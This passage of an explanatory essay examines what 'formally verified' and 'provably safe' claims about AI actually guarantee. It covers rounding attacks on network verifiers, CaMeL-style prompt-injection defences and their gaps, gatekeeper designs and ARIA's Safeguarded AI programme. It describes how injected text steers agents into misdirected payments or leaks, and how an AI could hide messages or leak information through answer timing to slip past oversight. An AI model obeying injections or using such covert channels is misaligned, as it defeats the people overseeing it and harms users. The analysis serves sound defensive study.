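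Other verifiers analyse the network itself instead of sampling its answers. Most treat it as a function of real numbers, which can have endless digits. But computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because there is no room to store the extra 1, while in 64-bit arithmetic it comes to 1. The order of the operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

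Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers could exploit rounding errors. They dimmed an image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just certify it, then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer. From there, they tried tiny random adjustments, looking for one where rounding errors changed the answer. They tested 64 images with five ways of running each network and found a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases.

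Some verifiers, including a few older than this attack, allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that this isn't enough. They added neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. These neurons calculate sums like the one above, and the result reveals what kind of computer the network is running on. One version got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, and every one missed a hidden fault that depended on precision.

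Every verifier also missed a fault that depended on an unusual order of addition, although that fault never appeared in the eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers did catch an easier fault, in a network that failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues point out that exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the network in use would still round. Bentley's proof of binary search had a similar flaw, but the problem is harder here because the order of additions can vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues suggest verifying the network for one fixed, predictable environment. Until verifiers can do that, the danger is greatest for a buyer who relies on a certificate to accept a network from a stranger. A network built in good faith is unlikely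 to contain neurons that detect its hardware, and Jia and Rinard had to search at the edge of the certified region to find their counterexamples.

### CaMeL and "provable security"

AI agents read emails and web pages and act for their users, for example by sending messages or making payments. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in the text that an agent reads, and the agent obeys them. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a defence called CaMeL. Its developers claimed "provable security" and "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration" (the second phrase is quoted in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

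Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. The reader extracts the address and document name from the notes but can't use any tools. Instructions hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

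They could still make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL guards against this by labelling each piece of data with its source and checking a policy before each action. If the address came from the notes and isn't one the user already trusts, CaMeL can stop and ask the user.

The guarantee is thus that the agent follows a plan made before it read any untrusted content, and that its actions obey the policies somebody wrote. The CaMeL paper says prompt injection is "not fully solved", because users have to write and maintain those policies, and those who get too many approval requests start to approve everything.

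In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, list other gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which an attacker may have talked the user into making. It doesn't block leaks through timing or the number of times a step repeats. It also doesn't check the text it shows to people, so a malicious document could produce a summary that tells an employee to forward a file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a similar system called FIDES, also treats attacks of this kind as out of scope. Its example is a travel assistant that an attacker has induced to praise a particular place.

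More surprisingly, there was no proof that CaMeL's tracking of data works. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and they found ways for secrets to escape the labels. One is a textbook problem from the 1970s, which looks roughly like this:

```
rich = true
tmp = true
if balance > threshold:  tmp = false
if tmp:                  rich = false
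if rich:                 send a message
```

The program sends a message only if the secret balance is above the threshold, so the message reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change the variable `rich`, so `rich` keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the message. An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the attacker's text never reaches the planner that writes the program, but a proof of soundness would still have had to account for the leak.

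Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved in Lean that its labels do control the flow of information. They tested an agent based on it, using three language models, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's plan had marked the file's contents as trusted, which the theorem permits, so sending money to the wrong person did not contradict the proof.

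### The price of saying no

An agent that refuses to do anything is safe from prompt injection, so a security result means little without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. For CaMeL on AgentDojo, this was 67% in an early version of the DeepMind paper, which its authors later revised. Two other teams ran their own tests in 2026:

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
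|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo, in *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Banking tasks with policies on, in Garby and colleagues | 18 of 48 | None in completed runs |
| Banking tasks with policies off, in Garby and colleagues | 32 or 34 of 48, depending on the model | A few |

Both teams were promoting rival systems, and *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of CaMeL, so the figures aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's. The banking results are the most informative because they compare CaMeL with and without its policies. Switching on the policies, which provide half of the guarantee, roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL could do.

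*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that the same problem affects machine-checked definitions of security. The paper compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the copy wouldn't also reveal. The paper proves in Isabelle that an agent meets this definition if it permanently loses every tool an injection could use as soon as it reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one action, and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets.

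As Dongol points out, a monitor that blocks every action also meets the definition, much as the empty list met the specification for sorting. The definition covers only leaks, so an agent that deleted its user's files on an attacker's instructions, without revealing anything, could still count as secure.

CaMeL's guarantee also weakens when people use the design in new settings. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL, and found that an attack could still succeed. Text that one agent treated as untrusted data reached the next agent as part of its instructions. As with Wi-Fi, combining secure parts produced an insecure system. A new protocol that keeps instructions and data separate between agents reduced successful attacks in the team's tests from 0.2% to none.

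*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that look at a screen and click on things. The planner has to prepare in advance for many situations, such as a pop-up window. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but can use a misleading image on a web page to make the agent choose the wrong planned step. Policies are little help because a click has no fixed meaning to check against them.

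### Amazon's 99%

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests chatbots' answers against a set of rules. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof that a large language model (LLM) response is accurate". When the feature went on general sale, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated that wording in November in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).

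AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the feature more exactly, as checking text "against policies you define". Suppose a company's handbook gives parental leave to staff after twelve months, and a chatbot tells someone with eight months' service that they qualify. Software has to translate both the handbook's rule and the chatbot's answer into logic before it can show that they conflict. It can prove that the two logical statements conflict, but not that they match the original English. The translation can go wrong in the same ways as the AI-written Lean statements in the previous section, which is why a product based on proof can have an accuracy below 100%.

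If the handbook is out of date, the check will approve outdated answers. "Accurate" here means consistent with the customer's rules. That is useful to know about a chatbot that explains those rules, but it is much less than the announcement implied. ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* reported at the time that outside experts didn't expect the feature to prevent every hallucination.

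The "up to" in the 99% figure suggests a best result rather than a typical one. Taken literally, the figure is also the share of correct responses that the check detects, and a check that approved every response would score 100%. A customer who wants to avoid hallucinations needs to know what share of wrong answers the check lets through.

### "Hallucination-free" mathematics

In July 2025, the American company Harmonic launched an app for its mathematical AI, Aristotle, and called Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". Harmonic makes this claim because Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, which checks them. In *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, Harmonic says it uses Lean to verify Aristotle's responses and "eliminate hallucinations".

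Harmonic reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs formally verified in Lean, and published them. The Decoder reported the company's view that formal verification removes the need for human review. This is a strong claim, but a largely fair one for the proofs. Language models often produce convincing arguments that contain a false step, and Lean will reject those unless it has a bug.

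Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Harmonic's *One month in*, an early post about Aristotle, explains that the system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean before solving it, so it can solve the wrong problem. Olympiad problems are short and famous, so many people can compare them with the Lean versions, but a user who enters a new problem and can't read Lean doesn't have that protection.

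People can misunderstand what has been proved even when an expert posed the problem. In late 2025 Harmonic announced that its AI, Aristotle, had proved Erdős Problem 124, one of many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) repeats this in its headline, but its summary says that the proof was of "a variant" of the problem. Anyone who read only the headline would have been wrong about what Aristotle proved, even though the proof wasn't a hallucination.

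In 2026 Harmonic described truthful AI in general as "a formal systems challenge rather than just a statistical one". A formal approach works for questions that have a formal statement, but most questions outside mathematics don't have one. For instance, Lean can check the arithmetic in a drug dose calculation, but not whether somebody weighed the patient correctly.

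## What do proposals for provably safe AI promise?

Some researchers hope to prove that a powerful AI system won't harm people, even if it becomes more intelligent than they are. They call their goal "provably beneficial", "provably safe" or "guaranteed safe" AI. Nobody has proved such a theorem about an advanced AI system, so for now the phrases describe research plans. The plans differ in what researchers would prove, and the boldest descriptions of them include stronger guarantees than the technical details do.

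### Russell's theorem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for "provably beneficial" AI in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell thinks giving a powerful machine a fixed goal is dangerous, because people rarely write down everything they care about. He proposes that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from how people behave.

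*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical version of this idea, a game in which a human and a machine share a score but only the human knows what raises it. To do well, the machine has to pay attention to the human and accept correction.

Russell's book sketches the kind of theorem that might follow. In simplified form, it goes like this:

> Suppose a machine has these components, connected to each other and to their surroundings in this way, with these learning algorithms and internal rewards. Then, with very high probability, its behaviour will be worth almost as much to people as the best behaviour possible for any machine with the same computing power and physical ability.

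This theorem is a template whose details Russell leaves blank. Even with the details filled in, it would guarantee less than "beneficial" suggests. It would hold only with "very high probability", because the machine can be unlucky in what it observes. The machine also only has to do well compared with similar machines, so a slow one could satisfy the theorem and still react too late to prevent an accident.

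The biggest assumption is about how people's behavior reflects their preferences. Suppose someone gambles every night and wishes they could stop. A system built on the assumption that people always do what they prefer will infer that this person loves gambling, and will help them find a casino. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many methods for learning preferences are highly sensitive to assumptions of this kind, and that most sources of data can't determine what somebody wants, however much data there is.

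Russell gives a similar warning about proofs in general. Structural engineers prove things about an imaginary building, and need experience to know which simplifications are safe. Proofs about computer security can fail because an attacker listens to the keyboard or measures the voltage, attacks that the model left out.

### Hardware that checks proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a much stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, whose subtitle calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. They reason that a superintelligent opponent will find any weakness people leave, so testing that finds no weaknesses isn't enough. But even such an opponent can't prove something false or do something impossible.

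Their plan uses powerful AI to do the difficult work without trusting it:

1. An AI learns how to perform a task, probably as a neural network.
2. AI tools turn what it learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification for which people are responsible. This is "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.
3. Chips, drones, laboratory machines and other hardware check the proof, and refuse to run any code that arrives without one.

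Checking is the easy part. A program that checks proofs in the Metamath language needs only about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished systems to contain few neural networks, because the insides of large language models look too messy to verify. They don't propose to prove anything about the language models themselves. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a demonstration in which a network learned to add binary numbers, a tool converted it into Python, and the researchers proved that the Python adds any two numbers correctly. He called this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, but nobody has one for the machine learning successes that the 2023 paper mentions, such as translation and chatbots.

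According to the paper's abstract, proof is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. Even if that is true, other methods might keep AI under control without a guarantee.

The paper says it would be "provably physically impossible" for a machine built this way to break its formal rules. In the talk, Tegmark made the stronger claim of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". But a machine can cause harm without breaking its rules. The paper says one can quite easily specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. It also says that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock that provably opened only for the valid code would have met the specification, but anyone who tried eight zeros could have opened it.

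Physics can't close this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, point out that even a perfect model of physical laws wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They also acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads the same row of memory so often that it disturbs the electric charge in neighboring rows and changes data it has no permission to change. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer with proofs that cover the physics of each chip, but those proofs would need a model of the chip that includes such effects.

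### What "guaranteed" means in Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple's paper has 17 authors, including Russell and Jeannette Wing. Wing had earlier called it "ridiculous" to claim that a whole system is proved correct. The paper defines Guaranteed Safe AI as any approach that has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. If an AI proposes settings for an electricity grid, the world model describes how those settings, the weather and demand affect the grid. The safety specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to be below one in a million. The verifier has to show that the proposed settings meet the specification in the model.

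The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. This table shows a few of them:

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the property holds in every possible world |
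| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Everything that people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | A valid limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

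A high level in one row doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, if a proof were at the top level of the last row but the simulator it covered were near the bottom of the first, the proof would give certainty about a simulation that nobody understands.

"Guaranteed" can therefore mean a proof that the system always meets the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or even an estimate that would become correct given unlimited computing time. All of these hold only relative to the world model, which is K, the domain assumption, in Zave and Jackson's terms. At level 9, a verifier may prove that the probability of failure is zero, but the paper adds that this is "relative to the world model".

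A footnote gives a simple way to allow for mistakes in the model. Suppose that an AI provably meets its specification for n steps, and that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Then:

```
P(meets the specification in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If the grid's AI makes one decision a second, it makes about 31.5 million in a year. By this formula, the operators can be 99% sure of a safe year only if ε is at most about one in three billion. Three billion seconds is about a century, so they could hardly establish that figure by watching the grid. The formula is pessimistic, because it treats every error in the model as a disaster. But it turns the guarantee into a probability that somebody has to estimate, much like Rushby's probability that a proved program is imperfect.

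### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the calculations engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge will bear. Dickson accepts estimates but objects to the hope of getting strong proofs about the physical world from models that are always simplified and uncertain.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes the example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and accepts that a guarantee is always about a model. She replies that a model can be imprecise and still be true. For example, a model that doesn't predict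 a machine's exact temperature can still be right that it will stay below 50 degrees. If the specification holds for every temperature below 50, it holds for the real one. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation.

Applied to the lift, this reply makes the assumption more likely to stay true but weakens what can be proved. The original argument assumed that the car travels exactly 8 inches after the motor stops, which was no longer true once the brakes wore. If the engineers assume only that it travels between 6 and 10 inches, the assumption will stay true for longer. But the car could then stop anywhere from 2.25 inches below the floor to 1.75 inches above it, so they can no longer prove that it stops within a quarter of an inch of the floor. For a lift, engineers can measure the brakes and choose a sensible range. For the effects of a very capable AI on society, nobody knows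 whether any range is both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful.

Dickson's second objection concerns missing data. Even with perfect rules for how the world changes, a proof about what will happen next needs detailed facts about the present, and nobody has them for a human body or a city. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs complete data, and that one can often set a limit on some quantity without it. That is true, but somebody still has to justify the limit. Her example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot is good enough to beat most human players. But as Ammann says, the simulator has no certified limit on its error, so it is an example of a useful model rather than a guarantee.

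Ammann's other defence is a monitor that compares what happens while the system runs with what the model predicts, and switches control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. In one design, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still return the system to safety if it took over a couple of steps from now, not that the main AI is safe in the long run. This suits a grid, where the backup can disconnect part of the network. It is harder to apply to an AI that gives people advice, because a backup controller can't take back advice they have already heard.

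Dickson also complains that advocates talk of 0% failure rates for complex AI in the physical world. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and no guarantee, and lists the weaker guarantees in the 2024 paper. Dickson's complaint is unfair to that paper, but it is reasonable when applied to the claim that the laws of physics can make harm impossible.

### Could a DNA machine demand proof of safety?

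Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification, but he argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some AI safety papers claim far too much for it. He thinks a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the model matches reality.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example comes from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which describes a scenario in which terrorists try to use AI to design a deadly virus and proofs stop them at every stage. An AI for biochemistry would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and machines that manufacture DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and a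 proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what is now possible.

Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This proposal is much more practical, and engineers might well manage it. But it isn't what most readers would understand by "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was fair.

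Ammann defended a more ambitious version. She argued that one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies, and that it is too hard at present. Checking only proteins may also not be enough, since influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface.

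With the version in the 2024 paper, that makes four different theorems about safe DNA synthesis:

| Source | What the proof would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | The design is safe for humans | Whether the model of human biology is right |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | The machine can't make certain pathogens | Whether the list includes every dangerous one |
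| Omohundro's reply | The machine makes only permitted sequences | Whether those are harmless, including when somebody joins them together |
| Ammann's reply | No protein in the virus can get it into a human cell | Whether the model covers every way in |

A newspaper could call any of the four a provably safe DNA machine.

### What the two sides still dispute

They no longer disagree about neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for formal tools to verify usefully. Ammann and Omohundro both agree, at least for the models that people worry about. Their proofs would be about what the AI proposes to do, and a separate "gatekeeper" would check each proposal before anything happened. (The certificates in the previous section do cover networks directly, but only for narrow properties such as robustness.)

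They disagree about how much of the danger a gatekeeper can handle. Ammann says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it can make a chatbot safe, because nobody can formally specify safety for ordinary language. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about such closed settings when asked whether their plan is feasible, but about powerful general AI when asked why it matters. He called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and researchers had only just received funding to test it.

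Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about the shifting subject is strong. A proof about a grid controller doesn't stop a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack on the grid. Ammann's best answer is that verified infrastructure would be harder to attack, whatever AI the attacker had. That would be valuable, but it would make society more resistant to dangerous AI without making the AI safe.

He was less convincing about monitors, which he thought were an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. If a proof depends on a domain assumption, people still have a reason to keep checking that assumption. His remark does show that the word "guarantee" can mislead, since he took it to mean that nothing was left to check.

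Ammann also considers an AI that hides messages or harmful side effects in its answers. If a proof shows that a problem has exactly one acceptable solution, the AI can only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. One reader pointed out that the AI could send more information by answering some questions faster than others, much as the password program leaked through its timing. Another asked how much economically valuable work consists of problems with a single provable answer, but nobody in the discussion offered a figure.

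Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people will stick to AI that only answers formal questions. Ordinary machine learning will often perform better, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. Omohundro responds by proposing gatekeepers around the machines that an agent would need to control. He admits that this would be easier if dangerous AI required enormous data centres, and that models small enough for a phone may soon be able to cause harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on global standards for hardware, so its guarantee doesn't cover powerful chips outside those standards.

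### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics make the opposite mistake and say that mathematics has already shown AI safety to be unverifiable. They usually cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953, or the older result behind it. The theorem says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. (It makes an exception for trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.)

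The proof is short. Suppose somebody had a checker that could decide whether any program ever launches a missile. Take a program P that has no access to missiles, and add one line:

```
run P
launch the missile
```

The new program launches the missile only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether P finishes. The same method would work for every such program. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes, so the checker can't exist.

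Turing's result rules out a checker that always gives the right answer about every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the developers of seL4 and CompCert did. They can also build a checker that accepts a program only when it comes with a valid proof. Such a checker will reject some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Omohundro responds to people who raise Turing's result by arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software if they design their own software to be provable.

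A gatekeeper shows how far this can go:

```
action = P(situation)
if action is on the approved list:  carry it out
otherwise:                          do nothing
```

P can be any program, including an AI that nobody understands. The gatekeeper carries out only approved actions whatever P does, and if P never finishes, nothing happens. The proof doesn't depend on predicting P's behaviour, but it assumes that P can affect the outside world only through the gatekeeper.

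Rice's theorem is also about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so in principle one could check them all. In practice, a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and the work of checking is a much bigger obstacle than the theorem. AI has begun to reduce that work by writing proofs. People still have to decide which actions belong on the approved list, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on that.

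### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, AI trained to use those tools, and applications. The first call for funding offered £3.5 million for the tools (ARIA, 2024).

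ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which it hoped would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Nine British teams received funding to work on quantitative guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). To work out what K should be, one team, led by a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

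In November 2025 ARIA stopped the second part, the training of specialised AI, and moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that general models would probably soon be able to do the job. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding.

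ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications, for a reason more damaging to the original idea. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than letting people chat with a general-purpose model. That made sense only if companies might hold back models that could do serious harm. ARIA now says events have falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so it loses much of its value when equally capable AI is available without one.

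Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now concentrates on using AI agents to prove that important software and hardware are secure. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight such projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme will end in late 2027.

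The new aim is much closer to the HACMS helicopter than to provably safe AGI, and Kathleen Fisher, who founded HACMS, now runs ARIA. Claims about HACMS also need checking. Ammann's 2025 reply said HACMS had shown how formal methods could "eliminate all exploitable bugs", but the project's own testers said only that the aircraft resisted most forms of attack. The 2026 plan is more careful, saying that verified components held up under sustained attack.

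As proofs written by AI grow, Ammann writes, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The plan also says more work is needed on how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them. Dickson had asked the same question. In 2025 Ammann answered that cryptography and tamper-proof hardware could link a proof to a particular machine, and the programme now treats this as a subject for research.

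## What should a reader ask of such a claim?

Most buyers can't ask ARIA's question because they receive only a phrase such as "formally verified", not a proof. Cohn's remedy after VIPER was to name the level the proof had reached. In 2018, Murray and van Oorschot asked how to label verified software so that non-experts notice the fine print, but they left the question open.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and speak only of verifying property X of Y. Keles argues that the old phrase worked tolerably well when proofs took years and researchers staked their reputations on them. Keles guesses that AI may since have multiplied the amount of software described this way by a thousand, and reviewers can't examine it all.

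Keles is right that advertisements and headlines should say "property X of Y" is verified, rather than just Y. Specialists can keep calling seL4 a verified kernel among themselves, because they know where to find its theorems. But Keles's wording still omits the assumptions, which he also wants people to list.

### Eight questions

The first question is about the property because a reader can't judge the other answers without knowing it. The sample answers are what two makers of electronic door locks might say.

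| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which property did you prove? | The motor turns only after somebody enters a valid code | That the lock is secure |
| 2. Of which artefact and version? | The compiled program in release 4.2 | Our smart lock range |
| 3. Under which assumptions? | A full list, including that the owner changes the factory code | The usual ones |
| 4. How much of the shipped code does the proof cover? | All 2,000 lines that control the motor, and none of the 30,000 in the phone app | Everything critical |
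| 5. Who wrote the specification, and who reviewed it? | Two of our engineers wrote it, and a locksmith and an outside laboratory reviewed it | An AI produced it from the code |
| 6. What checked the proof, and with which axioms? | A stated release of Rocq, with these two axioms | Our own verification engine |
| 7. Can outsiders rerun it? | Yes, with these files, in about six hours | The proofs are confidential |
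| 8. What did you test besides? | The keypad, the motor, the app, and our model of the chip | Nothing, because we have a proof |

The answer to the first question can differ even between "formally verified" products that do the same job. Apple has proved that the C code for ML-KEM in its corecrypto library computes what the standard requires. The developers of mlkem-native, another ML-KEM library, have proved that their C code is free of memory errors and integer overflows. They say that no machine-checked proof shows that this C code computes the right answer, although their proofs about the hand-written assembly routines do cover correctness.

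A version number for the source isn't always enough, because the same source can become different programs. Amazon's s2n-bignum, a library of arithmetic routines for cryptography, has proofs about the exact bytes of machine code. Its developers warn that if another project assembles the same source, nothing systematically checks that the bytes match. Some assemblers swap two operands of an instruction to save space, according to the mlkem-native developers. The resulting program may work just as well, but the proof doesn't cover it.

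A good list of assumptions shows customers which ones they have to keep true themselves. A lock that opens only for a valid code won't keep burglars out if the owner never changes the factory code, because burglars will know that code. The s2n-bignum developers provide a list that is close to ideal. It covers eleven risks, from a wrong formula in the specification to a caller who breaks the preconditions, and explains what the developers do about each. They also list what their model leaves out, including speculative execution, the guessing by processors that made Spectre possible.

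Even an honest list can be incomplete. The researchers who proved seL4's confidentiality theorem warned that the theorem might miss information left in parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor the proof covered.

Low coverage isn't always a bad sign. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, objects to treating verification like an attempt on Everest, where getting 99% of the way counts as failure. Verification of a real system is never complete, because the model of the hardware could always be more detailed. Whether low coverage is a problem depends on where the uncovered code is. The lock maker's 2,000 verified lines are enough if they alone control the motor, but not if the phone app can bypass them.

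Buyers need to know who reviewed the specification because few of them could do it themselves. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Short specifications are easier to review, and in s2n-bignum the specification for a multiplication routine can be a single formula, such as (m × n) mod p. Its developers admit that their SHA-3 specification looks more like a program, so they rely more on standard tests there.

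The checker should be small or have a long record, and preferably both. s2n-bignum uses HOL Light, whose core has about 400 lines, and its developers report that since 2003 nobody has found a bug there that would let it accept a false theorem. Outsiders should also be able to run the check. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr complained that Astrée, a tool used to prove that Airbus flight software is free of certain errors, was closed-source, so people had to take its results on trust. One of Astrée's developers agreed. Apple published its proofs in May 2026 for experts to evaluate, though some have a restrictive licence.

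The last question is how the developers tested what the proof doesn't establish. Paulson says the purpose of testing verified code is to test the model. For s2n-bignum, a program picks random instructions, runs them in the model and on a real processor, and compares the results. It runs for half an hour on eight processor cores during each round of automatic checks. Apple used ordinary tests for some message sizes that its tools couldn't cover, and simulations to look for leaks of secret information.

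Regehr also proposed a cruder test. A piano hangs over your chair, and a computer will cut the rope if the verified program ever makes a memory error. Would you stay in the chair while somebody attacks the program? Regehr suspected that few verification researchers trusted their own work that much.

### Two checks for proofs in Lean

Lean's editor puts a double blue tick beside a theorem once it accepts the proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the tick appears even if the theorem depends on another one that somebody left unproved. To find out, a user can type `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, and Lean lists every axiom on which the theorem depends:

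- `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are Lean's three standard axioms, and are harmless.
- `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.
- `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof uses the result of a compiled program, so Lean's compiler is part of the trusted base.
- Any other name is an assumption that somebody has added.

An added axiom can be reasonable, for example if it states an important known result that is too hard to prove in Lean. But Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

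The list doesn't show whether the theorem is the one the customer wanted. A supplier could define "prime" in an unusual way and prove an easy theorem about "primes". Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool that catches this. The customer writes the statement, without a proof, in a "challenge" file. The supplier sends a "solution" file containing the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox so malicious code can't alter the challenge. It then confirms that the statement and all the definitions it uses match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's checker accepts the proof.

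The Lean manual recommends comparator only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. It also classifies AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, so buyers of AI-verified software have good reason to use comparator.

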